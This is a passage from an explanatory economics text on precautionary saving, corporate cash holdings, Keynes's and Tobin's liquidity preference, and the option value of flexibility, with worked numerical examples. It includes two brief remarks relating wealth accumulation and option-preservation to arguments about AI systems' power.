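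- βG^(1−γ) × E[ψ^(1−γ)] < 1. The household's lifetime utility is finite if it always consumes its permanent income.
- (pRβ)^(1/γ)/R < 1. The fear of a year without income does not push consumption down to nothing.

A household can expect its ratio of cash to permanent income to rise when it is below the target and fall when it is above. Because the target is a ratio, a household whose income keeps growing will also keep adding dollars to its reserve. A reserve helps only with temporary losses. Deaton showed that impatient people who face only permanent shocks stay at their borrowing limit and hold no buffer.

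Direct evidence that people return to a target level of wealth is weaker than the buffer-stock model's popularity suggests. Jappelli, Padula and Pistaferri (2007), in *Household Saving Behavior*, used Italian surveys from 2002 and 2004 that asked people how much wealth they wanted for emergencies. They treated this amount as the target and tested whether working-age people save more when below it and spend more when above it. The results did not support the model, even among the groups most likely to behave this way.

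### When wealth grows without limit

Impatience keeps the reserve finite. In *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty*, Chamberlain and Wilson (2000) study what happens without it. Their saver lives forever, faces a borrowing limit, and always prefers more consumption, though utility has an upper bound. They assume nothing about the third derivative of the utility function. If the interest rate is constant, the long-run result depends mainly on βR, where β is the weight on next year's utility and R is one plus the interest rate.

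| βR | Future income | Consumption in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Certain or random | Grows without limit |
| Exactly 1 | Certain | Generally settles at a finite level |
| Exactly 1 | Random enough | Grows without limit, with probability one |
| Below 1 | Random | Stays finite with many utility functions, but not all |

"Random enough" means, roughly, that the saver can never know the total value of their future income precisely, however much they learn. Wealth must also grow without limit, since it pays for the consumption.

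The proof for βR = 1 uses the marginal value of wealth, which is how much one more dollar would add to the saver's expected utility. When the saver chooses optimally, this year's marginal value is at least as high as the average of next year's. Because the marginal value is never negative and never rises on average, it must eventually settle down. If it settled at a positive number, consumption would settle at a finite level too. But income would still be random, so with steady spending every surprise would add to the saver's wealth or subtract from it. Eventually the saver would either run short and have to cut back, or become rich enough that spending more would be better. Either way, consumption would not stay settled, so the marginal value of wealth must fall to zero, which means that consumption grows without limit.

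Slight impatience does not always stop wealth from growing without limit. With CARA utility, precautionary saving is the same at every level of wealth, so if it outweighs impatience for a poor saver, it also does for a rich one. The CARA saver from the last section has a coefficient of 0.01, an income that swings by 50 either way each year, and an interest rate of 4%. This saver's wealth tends to grow without limit whenever βR is above about 0.9998. The range between that and 1 is narrow, but a saver with constant relative risk aversion would have a finite reserve anywhere in it.

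The theorem describes an infinite horizon, so even a patient saver may accumulate wealth slowly. In Carroll's simulation without pay growth, βR is 0.9984, yet average wealth is only 2.26 years' income. The theorem also assumes that the interest rate stays fixed as the saver's wealth grows. If everyone tried to build an unlimited reserve, their saving would push the interest rate down until βR fell below one. Aiyagari (1993), in *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving*, modelled such an economy and found that precaution raised the national saving rate by less than 3 percentage points under moderate assumptions. In the published version (1994), the increase could be 7 to 14 points if earnings varied widely and bad spells lasted a long time.

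The argument about AI systems depends on agents wanting far more than a modest reserve. In these models, uncertainty leads an agent to accumulate without limit only if it is patient enough, is never satiated, and can keep earning a return that matches the rate at which it discounts the future.

### Insurance and dependable credit

The quadratic saver who could not borrow kept a reserve of 7.1. If a bank offered to lend up to 10 in a bad year, the reserve would fall to 4.3, and if it offered 25, the saver would keep nothing. Fairly priced insurance that halved the swings in income would also cut the reserve, by half to 3.6.

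But the bank has to keep its promise. If there were a 50% chance that it would withdraw the 25 in a bad year, the saver would hold 3.8, more than half of what they would hold with no bank.

Carroll's simulations show the same pattern. A safety net that replaces half of a household's income after a job loss, combined with a ban on borrowing, lowers average wealth from 0.43 to 0.28 years' income. If households can also borrow up to 0.3 years' income at the ordinary interest rate, average wealth falls to −0.03, and 61% of households are in debt. They are about as well protected as before, because their reserve now includes the credit they haven't used. When the loans cost 15% a year, average wealth is 0.11.

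With insurance, even a prudent person may save nothing. In Ventura and Horioka's example with logarithmic utility, a saver whose income next year will be either 3 above or 3 below its average puts aside 3.6 in cash without insurance and nothing with it.

*The Importance of Precautionary Motives for Explaining Individual and Aggregate Saving* (Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes, 1994) simulates households that face uncertain earnings, medical bills and lifespans, and that can neither insure fully nor borrow freely. The model matched total American wealth, and differences in wealth by age and education, better than a buffer-stock model or a simpler life-cycle model. *Precautionary Saving and Social Insurance* (1995), by the same economists, argues that welfare programmes open only to people with few assets discourage saving in two ways, by guaranteeing a minimum level of consumption and by taking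 benefits away from anyone who has saved too much to qualify.

### How much household wealth is precautionary

Estimates of how much precaution adds to household wealth range from almost nothing to about half. In *How Important Is Precautionary Saving?*, Carroll and Samwick (1998) used the same American survey that Carroll used for the income shocks. They estimated how wealth rises with the uncertainty of a household's income and calculated what people would own if everyone faced only as much uncertainty as the safest group. Ventura and Horioka report that the extra uncertainty accounted for 32% to 50% of the wealth in the sample. They also cite Skinner (1988), who attributed 56% of American household saving to income risk, though that figure refers to new saving, not accumulated wealth.

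At the other extreme, *Earnings Uncertainty and Precautionary Saving* (Guiso, Jappelli and Terlizzese, 1992) attributed only 2% of Italian households' net worth to precaution. It used a 1989 survey that asked people how they expected their earnings to change over the next year and how sure they were.

Part of the gap comes from how economists measure risk. Some past swings in income were expected or chosen, such as a year off to study, and researchers who count these as risk may misjudge how people respond to it. Asking people about their income over the next twelve months avoids this problem but misses the risk of a long decline, which would justify a large reserve.

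Business owners account for much of the rest. Their incomes are volatile and they tend to be wealthy, but they may hold wealth for other reasons, such as a business's need for capital. In *The Importance of Business Owners in Assessing the Size of Precautionary Savings*, Hurst, Lusardi, Kennickell and Torralba (2010) used data from the American survey for the 1980s and 1990s. Precaution seemed to explain as much as half of all wealth when they pooled owners with everyone else, but it explained less than 10% in each group when they analysed the two separately. This is strong evidence against the high estimates, because it shows how pooling could produce them from the same survey.

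The low estimates are also biased. Cautious people may choose safe jobs and still save a lot, which hides the effect of risk on saving. Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2005), in *Precautionary Savings and Self-Selection*, tested this using German reunification, which changed how risky East Germans' jobs were after they had chosen them. They found that cautious people did choose safe jobs, and that ignoring this could make precautionary saving look substantially smaller than it is.

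More recent work has looked for income risk that workers did not choose. *Firm-Related Risk and Precautionary Saving Response* (Fagereng, Guiso and Pistaferri, 2017) used Norwegian records to trace how shocks to employers affected workers' pay, and estimated relative prudence at about 2, the same as for a saver with logarithmic utility. Ventura and Horioka also report surveys from Japan, Europe and the United States, including one they published in 2025, in which a substantial proportion of households say they save as a precaution. Those answers cover illness, accidents and long life as well as lost earnings, so the effect of earnings risk alone could still be small.

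### Cash in firms

A company has no marginal utility of consumption, and its shareholders can spread their own risks by owning many companies. But it may still need a reserve if outside funding is expensive or unavailable when it needs money.

Suppose a firm cares only about its average profit. Next year it will have the chance to invest 60 in a project that returns 90, and its existing business will bring in either 20 or 100, with equal odds. It cannot borrow. If it pays all its cash to shareholders today, it will miss the project half the time, at an average cost of 15. If it keeps 40, it can always invest. Holding that 40 costs only 2 if taxes and lost returns come to 5% a year, so the firm keeps it. It has no reason to keep more, and if a bank would reliably lend it 40 on fair terms, it would keep nothing.

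In *The Cash Flow Sensitivity of Cash*, Almeida, Campello and Weisbach (2004) studied American manufacturers from 1971 to 2000. They found that firms that probably had trouble raising money saved part of their incoming cash, while firms with easy access to finance showed no systematic tendency to do so. General caution among managers would not obviously produce that difference.

Cash holdings at the average American industrial firm also rose, from 10.5% of assets in 1980 to 23.2% in 2006 (Bates, Kahle and Stulz, 2009, *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?*). By 2006, the average firm had enough cash to repay all its debts. Bates, Kahle and Stulz attribute the increase to riskier cash flows, smaller inventories, fewer unpaid customer bills and more spending on research and development. They found no consistent evidence that managers were hoarding cash at shareholders'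 expense.

Begenau and Palazzo (2021), in *Firm Selection and Corporate Cash Holdings*, trace the rise in average cash holdings to changes in the kind of company that joins the stock market, so the rise does not mean that a typical firm kept adding to its reserve. More of the newcomers do a lot of research, make little or no profit at first, and arrive with a great deal of cash. This still fits an explanation based on financing limits, since a half-finished research project is poor security for a loan.

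Taxes also explain part of the cash that companies hold. Faulkender, Hankins and Petersen (2019), in *Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash*, separated the cash American multinationals held at home from the cash they held abroad. Precautionary motives helped explain the domestic cash, but low foreign tax rates explained much of the foreign cash.

The first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic showed how firms behave when they doubt that credit will remain available. *The Risk of Being a Fallen Angel and the Corporate Dash for Cash in the Midst of COVID* (Acharya and Steffen, 2020) uses daily data on American firms' credit lines, which are loans a bank has agreed in advance to make on request. Firms of every credit quality drew on their lines and held more cash. After the government intervened to calm the markets, only the highest-rated firms could switch to raising cash from investors.

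## Keynes and Tobin on why people hold money that earns nothing

The last two sections covered how much people save. Keynes (1936), in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, treated the form in which they hold their savings as a separate decision. People first choose how much of their income to save, and then how much of their savings to hold as money rather than as bonds, shares or houses, which usually pay better. Keynes called the second choice liquidity preference. Liquidity is how quickly and cheaply an owner can turn an asset into something else at a predictable value.

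Somebody who keeps savings under a mattress saves as much as a neighbour who buys bonds, yet earns no interest. Keynes concluded that interest is a reward for giving up liquidity, not for saving. Bibow (2005), in *Liquidity Preference Theory Revisited*, calls the theory probably the most controversial of the book's core parts. Whatever determines interest rates, people do hold large amounts of money that pays little or nothing, and that needs explaining. (Bibow points out that by "cash" Keynes meant ready money in general. Keynes usually counted bank deposits as money, and occasionally treasury bills, which are short-term government debt.)

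### Three motives for holding money

Keynes's transactions motive comes from the gap between receiving money and spending it. A worker who earns $3,000 a month and spends it evenly holds $1,500 on average. If the employer paid weekly, the average would be about $350. Firms also need money because they pay their costs before they sell their goods.

The precautionary motive is to hold money for sudden expenses, unexpected bargains and debts that must be paid in money. Keynes thought that cheap and reliable borrowing would weaken both this motive and the transactions motive. This fits the saver in the last section who kept no reserve once a bank promised a large enough loan.

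The speculative motive depends on how bond prices move. A consol is a bond that pays a fixed sum every year forever. If it pays £4 and the interest rate is 4%, it sells for £100. If the rate rises to 4.17% during the year, the price drops to £96, and the loss cancels the year's interest. If the rate starts at 2%, a rise to only 2.04% has the same effect. Keynes wrote that a rate this low "leaves more to fear than to hope", and that anyone who expects a larger rise should sell their bonds and hold cash while they wait.

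Tobin (1958), in *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk*, worked out what this implies for one investor. An investor who is certain that next year's rate will be e should hold only bonds if today's rate is above e/(1 + e), and only cash if it is below. One who expects 5% switches at 4.76%. The public as a whole moves into cash gradually as rates fall, but only because people expect different future rates.

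Tobin saw two problems with this account. Real investors often hold both cash and bonds, which nobody in the model would do. The economist Wassily Leontief had also objected that if rates stay low long enough, people will come to think of them as normal and stop expecting a rise, and the speculative motive will disappear.

### Comparing a machine with cash

Later in the book, Keynes put all assets on one scale. The total return on an asset over a year, measured in money, is

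q − c + l + a,

where q is what the asset yields in use, c is the cost of keeping it, l is its liquidity premium and a is the expected change in its price. The liquidity premium is what people would give up for the convenience and security of having the asset at their disposal.

Suppose a machine costs $100,000. Over the next year it will earn $12,000 and need $3,000 of maintenance, and at the end its owner expects to sell it for $95,000.

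| | Machine | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Yield, q | 12% | 0% |
| Carrying cost, c | 3% | 0% |
| Liquidity premium, l | 0% | 4% |
| Expected appreciation, a | −5% | 0% |
| Total | 4% | 4% |

This owner does not mind which they hold. An owner who chooses cash will still have exactly $100,000 at the end of the year, having given up $4,000 for a convenience that leaves no visible result.

If people become more anxious and the premium on cash rises to 8%, the machine will have to return 8% too. It still brings in $104,000 by the end of the year, so it is worth only $104,000/1.08, or about $96,300. If it costs $100,000 to build, nobody will order one. Keynes used this to explain unemployment. When people want money instead of machines, machine builders lose their jobs, and no private firm can hire them to produce money.

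Most assets become a burden in large quantities. A little spare wheat is useful, but a barn full of it costs a lot to store and may rot. Money costs almost nothing to keep, so Keynes thought its appeal would fall much more slowly as people held more of it. He saw merit in a proposal to make people pay for regular stamps on their banknotes, which would give money a carrying cost.

Equipment can also be somewhat liquid. Keynes imagined an economy without money and listed three ways its equipment might differ: how many kinds of goods it could help to make, how stable the value of those goods was, and how soon the owner could sell the output and buy something else. The first is close to the "plasticity" Alchian and Woodward described. A versatile machine could still be a poor store of wealth if all its products went in and out of fashion together.

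The formula alone does not explain why people hold money, because an economist can make any choice between cash and a machine look sensible by picking a suitable liquidity premium. Keynes and Tobin explained the source of that premium differently.

### Distrust of one's own forecasts

In *The General Theory of Employment*, a reply to critics of his 1936 book, Keynes (1937) described the desire to hold money as "a barometer of the degree of our distrust" of our own calculations about the future. He distinguished this distrust from ordinary risk, such as that faced by a roulette player, who knows the odds. Nobody knew the odds of a European war, or of a given copper price in twenty years' time.

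People have to act anyway, so they rely on conventions. They assume that the present is a good guide to the future, that current prices reflect a sound view of what is coming, and that the majority is better informed than they are. These conventions can collapse without warning, and then people want to hold money. Since the public cannot create more of it, Keynes expected a panic mainly to raise interest rates and lower the prices of other assets, with little change in the total amount of money hoarded.

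Suppose two toy makers each give a new toy a 50% chance of selling. One has sales records for a thousand similar toys, and the other is guessing. Expected utility theory implies that they should hold the same amount of cash if they have the same utility function and payoffs. In Keynes's account, the one who is guessing may want more cash, because the liquidity premium depends partly on how confident people are in their estimates.

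Post-Keynesian economists treat this kind of uncertainty as central to what money is for. Lucarelli (2011), in *Money and Keynesian Uncertainty*, quotes Paul Davidson's argument that money has special properties as a store of wealth because it lets people put off large, rigid commitments. (Being able to choose later has value even when the probabilities are known.) Lucarelli also stresses that firms contract to pay future wages and debts in fixed amounts of money, and need money to meet these obligations whatever else happens.

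In *The Liquidity of Money*, Hayes defines liquidity as the degree to which an asset's value, in terms of consumer goods, is unaffected by changes in long-term expectations. By this definition, the liquidity premium is compensation for a possible loss that nobody can assign a probability to. Hayes therefore thinks that Tobin's model, in which investors know the spread of possible returns, leaves out what Keynes was trying to explain.

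The post-Keynesian account explains sudden rushes into cash well, such as the one by American firms in the first weeks of the pandemic. It is less useful for working out how much money someone should hold, because "we do not know" does not by itself imply an amount. A general distrust of forecasts is not automatically a reason to hold money either, since anyone who holds it is relying on a forecast that it will keep its value. Keynes noted that money quickly loses its liquidity when people expect sharp changes in its supply. The savers in the last two sections also show that people can want a reserve even when they know the odds exactly.

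### Tobin's cautious investor

Tobin kept the probabilities but dropped the assumption that investors hold firm opinions about interest rates. In his model, an investor divides a fixed sum between cash, which pays nothing, and consols, which pay interest at rate r. The price of consols may rise or fall, but the investor expects no change on average. The standard deviation of the gain or loss on each dollar of consols is σ.

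If the investor puts a share A of the money in consols, the average return on the whole sum is Ar and its standard deviation is Aσ, so return and risk both rise in proportion to A. Tobin justified looking only at these two numbers by assuming either that the investor has quadratic utility or that returns follow a distribution, such as the normal, that is completely described by its average and standard deviation.

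Take an investor whose utility from a return R is R − R², for returns up to 50%. The average of R² is the square of the average return plus the variance, so expected utility is

Ar − A²(r² + σ²).

The first term is the benefit of a higher average return, and the second is the cost of risk together with the falling value of extra gains. Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives

A = r/[2(r² + σ²)].

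Let r be 5%, and let consols rise or fall by 20% with equal odds. The formula gives A = 0.05/0.085, or about 0.59. With $100,000, the investor buys about $59,000 of consols and keeps about $41,000 in cash. The portfolio's average return is 2.9%, with a standard deviation of 11.8%.

If consols become riskier while their average return stays at 5%, the investor moves into cash.

| Possible rise or fall in consols | Share in consols | Share in cash |
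|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 59% | 41% |
| 30% | 27% | 73% |
| 40% | 15% | 85% |

In this model, the investor never moves entirely into cash as long as consols offer any positive average return. When A is close to 0, a small purchase of consols raises the average return in proportion to A, while the utility lost to risk grows only with A². A desire for safety can therefore explain holding a lot of money, but not holding only money.

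Tobin's investor has quadratic utility and therefore no prudence, yet risk to consols still makes them hold a larger share of their savings in cash. But Tobin holds total savings fixed. Selden and Wei found that people who can also change how much they save may end up with less of the safe asset.

The model also produces the link between interest rates and cash that Keynes wanted, without assuming that investors disagree. With σ at 20%, the investor keeps 63% in cash when consols pay 3%, 41% when they pay 5%, and none when they pay 10%. Tobin recognised that a higher rate can have the opposite effect, since an investor who earns more on each bond can get the same income from fewer of them. For the investor in this example, that would happen only if the interest rate exceeded σ.

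Investors respond to the risk they bear themselves. Suppose consols can rise or fall by 30%, and the government introduces a 50% tax on interest and gains that also refunds half of any loss. The tax halves both the return and the risk of each consol. An investor with 27% of a portfolio in consols then raises that share to 54% to restore the original combination of risk and return.

Tobin showed that the reasoning extends to many risky assets. Two investors who have the same beliefs and both hold some cash should hold the risky assets in the same proportions, however cautious each is. The more cautious one keeps more cash. This works only if cash is completely safe, so Tobin limited the model to assets with values fixed in money and set aside the risk of inflation, which affects them all.

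### Why hold cash when a safe bill pays interest?

Suppose the government also sells a one-year bill that pays a certain 3%. An investor who won't need the money until the year is up has no reason to hold cash, because each dollar moved from cash to the bill earns three cents, whatever happens to consols. In the example with a 20% risk, the investor now puts 23% in consols and 77% in the bill. The amount held in safe assets has nearly doubled, but none of it is cash. Even a bill that paid 0.1% would replace all the cash.

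The main objection to Tobin's model is that safe assets which pay interest, such as short-term bills, are better than cash for spreading investment risk. Chang, Hamberg and Hirata (1983) make this objection in *Liquidity Preference as Behavior toward Risk Is a Demand for Short-Term Securities*, and Kapur (2025) agrees in *A Re-Consideration of Money Demand Theory*. Calling the bills "money", as Keynes occasionally did, would preserve the model's conclusion about safe assets but would not explain why people hold money that earns nothing.

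In a footnote, Tobin quotes Paul Samuelson, who points to a better explanation. With no uncertainty and no friction in transactions, Samuelson wrote, any two assets would have the same yield, and people would use securities as money. Liquidity preference therefore explains why money pays less than other assets, not why interest exists. Cash and a safe bill are equally safe, so the gap between their yields comes from the trouble of turning the bill into a payment. If selling a $1,000 bill costs $5, a person who needs the money in a month would lose by buying one, since a month's interest at 3% a year is only $2.50. Over a year the interest is $30, and the bill is the better choice.

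Uncertainty about when the owner will need to pay also matters. Kapur models a person who may face an unavoidable bill, such as a medical expense, partway through the period. They can pay it from cash at no cost or from a savings deposit that charges for withdrawals. Suppose the deposit would earn $20 on each $1,000 if left alone, but an early withdrawal would cost $50 and lose the interest. With a 20% chance of needing the money, the deposit earns $6 more than cash on average. With a 40% chance, it earns $8 less. A risk-averse person prefers cash more strongly than these averages suggest, because the deposit has its lowest return when the expense arises.

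In Kapur's simulations, making risky securities riskier reduces the demand for cash and increases the demand for savings deposits, even though the chance of a medical bill stays the same. This looks like the reverse of Tobin's result. It probably happens because people cut back on risky securities so sharply that their wealth becomes safer overall, which makes them more willing to risk a withdrawal charge. Overall risk also falls in Tobin's model, where the standard deviation of the whole portfolio drops from 11.8% to 8.1% when the possible swing in consols grows from 20% to 30%. *Uncertainty and Liquidity* (1989) also assumes that money provides services no other asset does, and its model too reverses some of the usual effects of risk on investors' choices.

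In *Precautionary Money Demand in a Business-Cycle Model*, Telyukova and Visschers (2013) report that people hold a significant amount of money as a precaution. In their model, people do this because each is uncertain about their own need for ready money and cannot insure against it. This is closer to Keynes's precautionary motive than to the fear of falling bond prices that Tobin described.

The safety of money and its usability are therefore separate properties, though the ordinary meaning of liquidity includes both. A fixed-term deposit is safe, but its owner may pay a heavy penalty for spending it early. Listed shares are easy to sell, but their price isn't guaranteed, especially when many owners want to sell at once. Hayes makes a similar point about land. People in farming economies valued it as a stable store of wealth, even though it was slow to sell and never served as everyday money.

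The toy manufacturer who could not bear to lose $64,000 could put the whole $100,000 into a one-year bill and earn interest, but the manufacturer with rent due in June needs something he can use to pay it then.

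## Flexibility: keeping resources uncommitted until more is known

One of the toy manufacturers in the opening example expects to learn by spring which toys children want this year. Buying a machine today would make it expensive to act on that news, so keeping the $100,000 uncommitted can make sense even if the manufacturer is indifferent to risk, has a bank willing to lend, and owns plenty of safe assets.

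Economists came to this idea from several directions. In 1939 George Stigler compared a factory that is very cheap to run at one level of output with another that costs slightly more at that level but less at most others. In 1942 Albert Hart showed that a firm able to revise its plans must look beyond the average forecast, even if it cares only about its average profit. *Liquidity Preference and Information* (Kapur, 2010) traces the application to money through Jacob Marschak (1949), Jack Hirshleifer (1972) and John Hicks (1974). For Hicks, liquidity matters when people make decisions in sequence and learn something in between, and an early decision limits the later ones or makes them more expensive. If this year's decision had no effect on next year's, people could do whatever looked best each year and would have no particular reason to stay liquid.

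### Buying a tool now or waiting for news

Suppose the coming year will be either a bear year or a car year, with equal odds. A machine for the right toy earns $10,000 after its cost, and a machine for the wrong toy earns $2,000. Either machine therefore earns $6,000 on average if the manufacturer buys it now.

The manufacturer could instead keep the money until after a toy fair. Waiting costs 2 in lost sales, but the fair will give a signal about which toy will be popular. The signal is correct with probability p. If the manufacturer buys the machine it points to, waiting earns

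10p + 2(1 − p) − 2 = 8p.

A risk-neutral manufacturer, who cares only about the average, should keep the money if 8p is more than 6, that is, if p is above 0.75.

If the payoffs widen to 12 for the right machine and 0 for the wrong one, buying now still earns 6 on average. Waiting earns 12p − 2, so the manufacturer should keep the money if p is above two thirds.

| Accuracy of the signal | Buy now | Wait, payoffs 10 and 2 | Wait, payoffs 12 and 0 |
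|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 70% | 6 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 80% | 6 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| 100% | 6 | 8 | 10 |

With a 70% signal, the wider payoffs make the manufacturer switch from the machine to money. With a 50% signal, which is no better than tossing a coin, they make no difference. More generally, if the payoffs are 6 + d and 6 − d, waiting is better when

d(2p − 1) > 2.

The left side multiplies what is at stake by how much the signal reveals, so it is zero if either is zero. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to hold money only if some of the uncertainty will be resolved in time to act. A farmer who will learn the price of wheat only at harvest, when it is too late to plant something else, gains nothing by staying flexible and may prefer to sell the crop in advance at a fixed price.

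Risk aversion can even make holding money less attractive here. Suppose these earnings are all the manufacturer has, and utility is their square root. Buying now gives an expected utility of ½√10 + ½√2, or about 2.29, and waiting gives p√8. For waiting to be worthwhile, the signal must now be right at least 81% of the time, because a manufacturer who waits and then buys the wrong machine ends up with nothing.

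As with Tobin's investor, a safe bill that pays interest would be better than cash here, unless the news could come before the bill matures.

Environmental economists apply the same reasoning to irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. Following work by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and by Claude Henry in 1974, they speak of the "option value" of leaving the land alone until more is known. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that option value differs from the value of the information to the whole decision, although one sets a bound on the other. In the toy example with payoffs of 10 and 2, an 80% signal raises the value of waiting from 4 to 6.4, an option value of 2.4. But the fair makes the manufacturer only 0.4 better off, since without it they would have bought a machine at once and earned 6.

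### Does flexibility deserve a bonus?

*Decision Flexibility* (Chávez and Shachter, 2013) shows that, for one common notion of flexibility, giving the flexible choice extra credit on top of these averages would be double counting. The paper defines the brittleness of an action as the average amount by which it falls short of the best action in hindsight. In the toy example, the best action in hindsight is always to buy the right machine straight away, for 10. Buying a machine now falls short of this by 4 on average, and waiting for an 80% signal by 3.6. Because every action is measured against the same benchmark, the least brittle action is always the one with the highest expected utility.

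This covers only the possibilities that the agent has thought of. Chávez and Shachter imagine a clairvoyant, who can answer well-defined questions such as whether this will be a bear year, and a psychic, who can also answer "Will anything strange happen?" Money seems especially useful against strange events, since its owner does not need to know in advance what to spend it on. But Chávez and Shachter think it infeasible to plan for every unlisted possibility. They suggest testing how well a plan performs when beliefs about the listed uncertainties change, and using the result as a clue to how it would perform under unlisted ones. The plan that does best on their test isn't always the one with the highest expected utility.

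### Ranking positions by how easily one can leave them

Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, put the argument into a general form. An agent takes a first position, a, then receives a signal about the state of the world, s, and then takes a second position, b. The agent learns the true state only afterwards. The total payoff is

r(a, s) + u(b, s) − c(a, b, s),

where r is the return on the first position, u is the return on the second, and c is the cost of switching between them. In the toy example, s is the popular toy and a is either money or a machine. Money has a lower r, because of the lost sales, but its owner can switch to either machine for nothing. The example assumed that switching from one machine to the other was too expensive to consider.

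One position is more flexible than another if, whatever the state and however much the agent is prepared to spend on switching, it gives access to every new position that the other does. Staying put does not count as a new position. The owner of a bear machine can have a bear machine next year for nothing, while someone with cash may have to pay delivery charges to get one. If Jones and Ostroy had counted this, cash would not be more flexible than the machine. (Formal definitions of power for AI systems also compare what different positions leave within reach.)

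This definition cannot rank many positions. For example, one machine may be cheaper to convert to making dolls, while another is cheaper to convert to making trains. Portfolios are even harder to rank, because investors usually expect to sell some assets and keep others. The economist Steven Goldman found in 1978 that a risk-neutral firm could have good reason to hold almost any mixture of liquid and illiquid assets. As the future became more certain, the firm tended to drop assets of middling liquidity, keeping low-yielding liquid assets that it expected to sell and high-yielding illiquid ones that it expected to hold.

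A position can be flexible in one way and rigid in another, as the repair shop at the remote mine was. A barn that suits several kinds of livestock may cost more than a plain cattle shed, and so tie up more money in something the farmer may be unable to sell.

Jones and Ostroy represent the amount of information an agent expects to receive by how much its later beliefs could vary. Before the toy fair, the manufacturer thinks there is a 50% chance of a bear year. After a signal that is right 90% of the time, they will think the chance is either 90% or 10%. After a signal that is right 60% of the time, they will think it is either 60% or 40%. The later beliefs average 50% in both cases, so a better signal produces a mean-preserving spread of beliefs, just as widening the payoffs from 10 and 2 to 12 and 0 produced a mean-preserving spread of earnings.

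If the alternative to money is completely irreversible, the prospect of more information can only strengthen the case for money. News doesn't help someone who cannot change course, so it leaves the value of the irreversible position unchanged, and it cannot lower the value of money because the holder can always ignore it. The prospect of news can justify holding money even when another asset is certain to earn more in each period taken separately, because money lets its owner combine this period's safety with next period's best investment. Jones and Ostroy also showed that no such rule holds in general when the alternatives are partly reversible.

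### When better information favours the less flexible choice

Suppose first that the manufacturer could exchange one machine for the other at a cost of 3. With a perfect signal, a manufacturer who buys a machine now will need to exchange it half the time, and so will earn 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 on average, compared with 8 from waiting. When this exchange is possible, holding money is the worse choice however accurate the signal is, because buying a machine now no longer means giving up the option to change.

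The prospect of information can also reduce the demand for flexibility. Suppose a manufacturer must choose between two workshops that can both make bears or cars. One can also make a plain ball, but costs 1 more. Bear years and car years are equally likely. Bears earn 10 in a bear year, cars earn 10 in a car year, and each earns nothing in the other. The ball earns 7 every year. If the manufacturer won't know the kind of year before deciding what to make, it should choose the workshop that can make the ball, because 7 − 1 = 6 is more than the average of 5 from bears or cars. If it will know, it will never make the ball, so it should choose the cheaper workshop and earn 10 instead of 9.

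Arrow, quoted by Kapur, remarked that the link between information and flexibility is intuitive, but that it is hard "to define the concepts rigorously and get definite results". Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a condition that determines which way the prospect of information shifts today's choice. The condition is hard to check directly because it applies to a function that summarises the best the agent can do later. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, restate it in terms of a model's basic features and prove that the effect is generally ambiguous. They also identify every type of model in which the effect is unambiguous. These include the classic models in the literature, so familiar examples may make the link look more reliable than it is.

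Kapur's own condition requires the advantage of the more liquid position to grow as the agent expects more precise information. The workshop example doesn't meet this condition, because the advantage of being able to make the ball shrinks from 2 to 0. Kapur shows that at least a weak version of the condition, in which the advantage never shrinks, holds in two common situations. In one, the agent chooses between cash and irreversible investments, as in the original toy example. In the other, the agent decides how much cash to keep, the amount kept limits how much they can invest later, and each extra dollar invested adds no more than the last.

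If a project is equally likely to gain or lose 30 cents for each dollar invested, an investor who will learn nothing more about it has no reason to keep cash for it. An investor who will learn the outcome in advance can choose to invest only when the project will succeed, and so gains an average of 15 cents for each dollar kept. That makes keeping the dollar worthwhile if doing so costs 10 cents. If the information is right only 80% of the time, the average gain falls to 9 cents, which is less than the cost.

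### Unsure of one's own tastes

The manufacturer in these examples is waiting to learn about the market, while the diner in Kreps's theorem behaves as if waiting to learn about their own tastes. The theorem requires the diner's ranking of menus to meet two conditions besides ordinary consistency. A menu must be at least as good as any part of it. And if adding steak to a menu makes no difference, adding steak must still make no difference after the menu has grown in other ways. With a finite number of possible items, Kreps proved that such a person ranks each menu M by

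V(M) = Σₛ max U(x, s),

where s is one of the person's possible future tastes, U(x, s) is the value of item x under that taste, and the maximum is over the items in M. The person acts as if they will find out their taste and then take the best item available.

Suppose a diner booking a restaurant has a 70% chance of wanting fish and a 30% chance of wanting steak. The dish they want is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 4. A fish-only menu is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, a steak-only menu is worth 5.8, and a menu with both is worth 10. Adding steak to the fish menu is therefore worth 1.8, the 30% chance that the diner wants steak times the 6 they gain from having it instead of fish.

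An option the diner would never choose is worth nothing, and the value of any other option depends on what else is on the menu. If the fish restaurant already serves lamb, which is worth 9 to the diner when they want steak, adding steak is worth only 0.3. In Kreps's formula, adding items to a menu can lower the value of any further item but never raise it.

The number of options is a poor guide to their value. The operational researcher Jonathan Rosenhead proposed a planning measure based on counting options, and applied it to a 14-year-old choosing school subjects. For each choice, it divides the number of acceptable careers left open by the total number of acceptable careers. Choosing subjects by this measure gives the same answer as maximising expected value only if every acceptable career is equally good and equally likely to be the one the pupil wants.

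Money fits Kreps's account because it works like a menu of everything it can buy. At given prices, $200 will buy anything that $100 will, so having $200 is never worse for someone with these preferences. How much better it is depends on whether they might want something that costs more than $100. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, by Krishna and Sadowski, extends the idea to saving, where each year's spending also determines how much choice is left for later years.

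A longer menu can be worse for a person who fears temptation. Someone on a diet may prefer a restaurant that does not serve cake, which violates the first of Kreps's conditions. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extend the theory to people who sometimes want to restrict their later choices. General-purpose resources have the same drawback for such people, who may lock their savings in a pension to avoid spending them.

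Kreps's theorem also does not determine what the person believes, because a 30% chance that steak will be better by 6 has the same effect on the value of a menu as a 60% chance that it will be better by 3. Dekel and colleagues study a richer set of choices and can identify the possible tastes uniquely. Ahn and Sarver (2021) also use the item that the person eventually picks, which lets them separate how likely a taste is from how much it matters. They can then describe people who predict their own choices correctly and people who completely overlook some of their future tastes. For example, a diner who always books the fish restaurant and often regrets it has uncertain tastes but no preference for flexibility.

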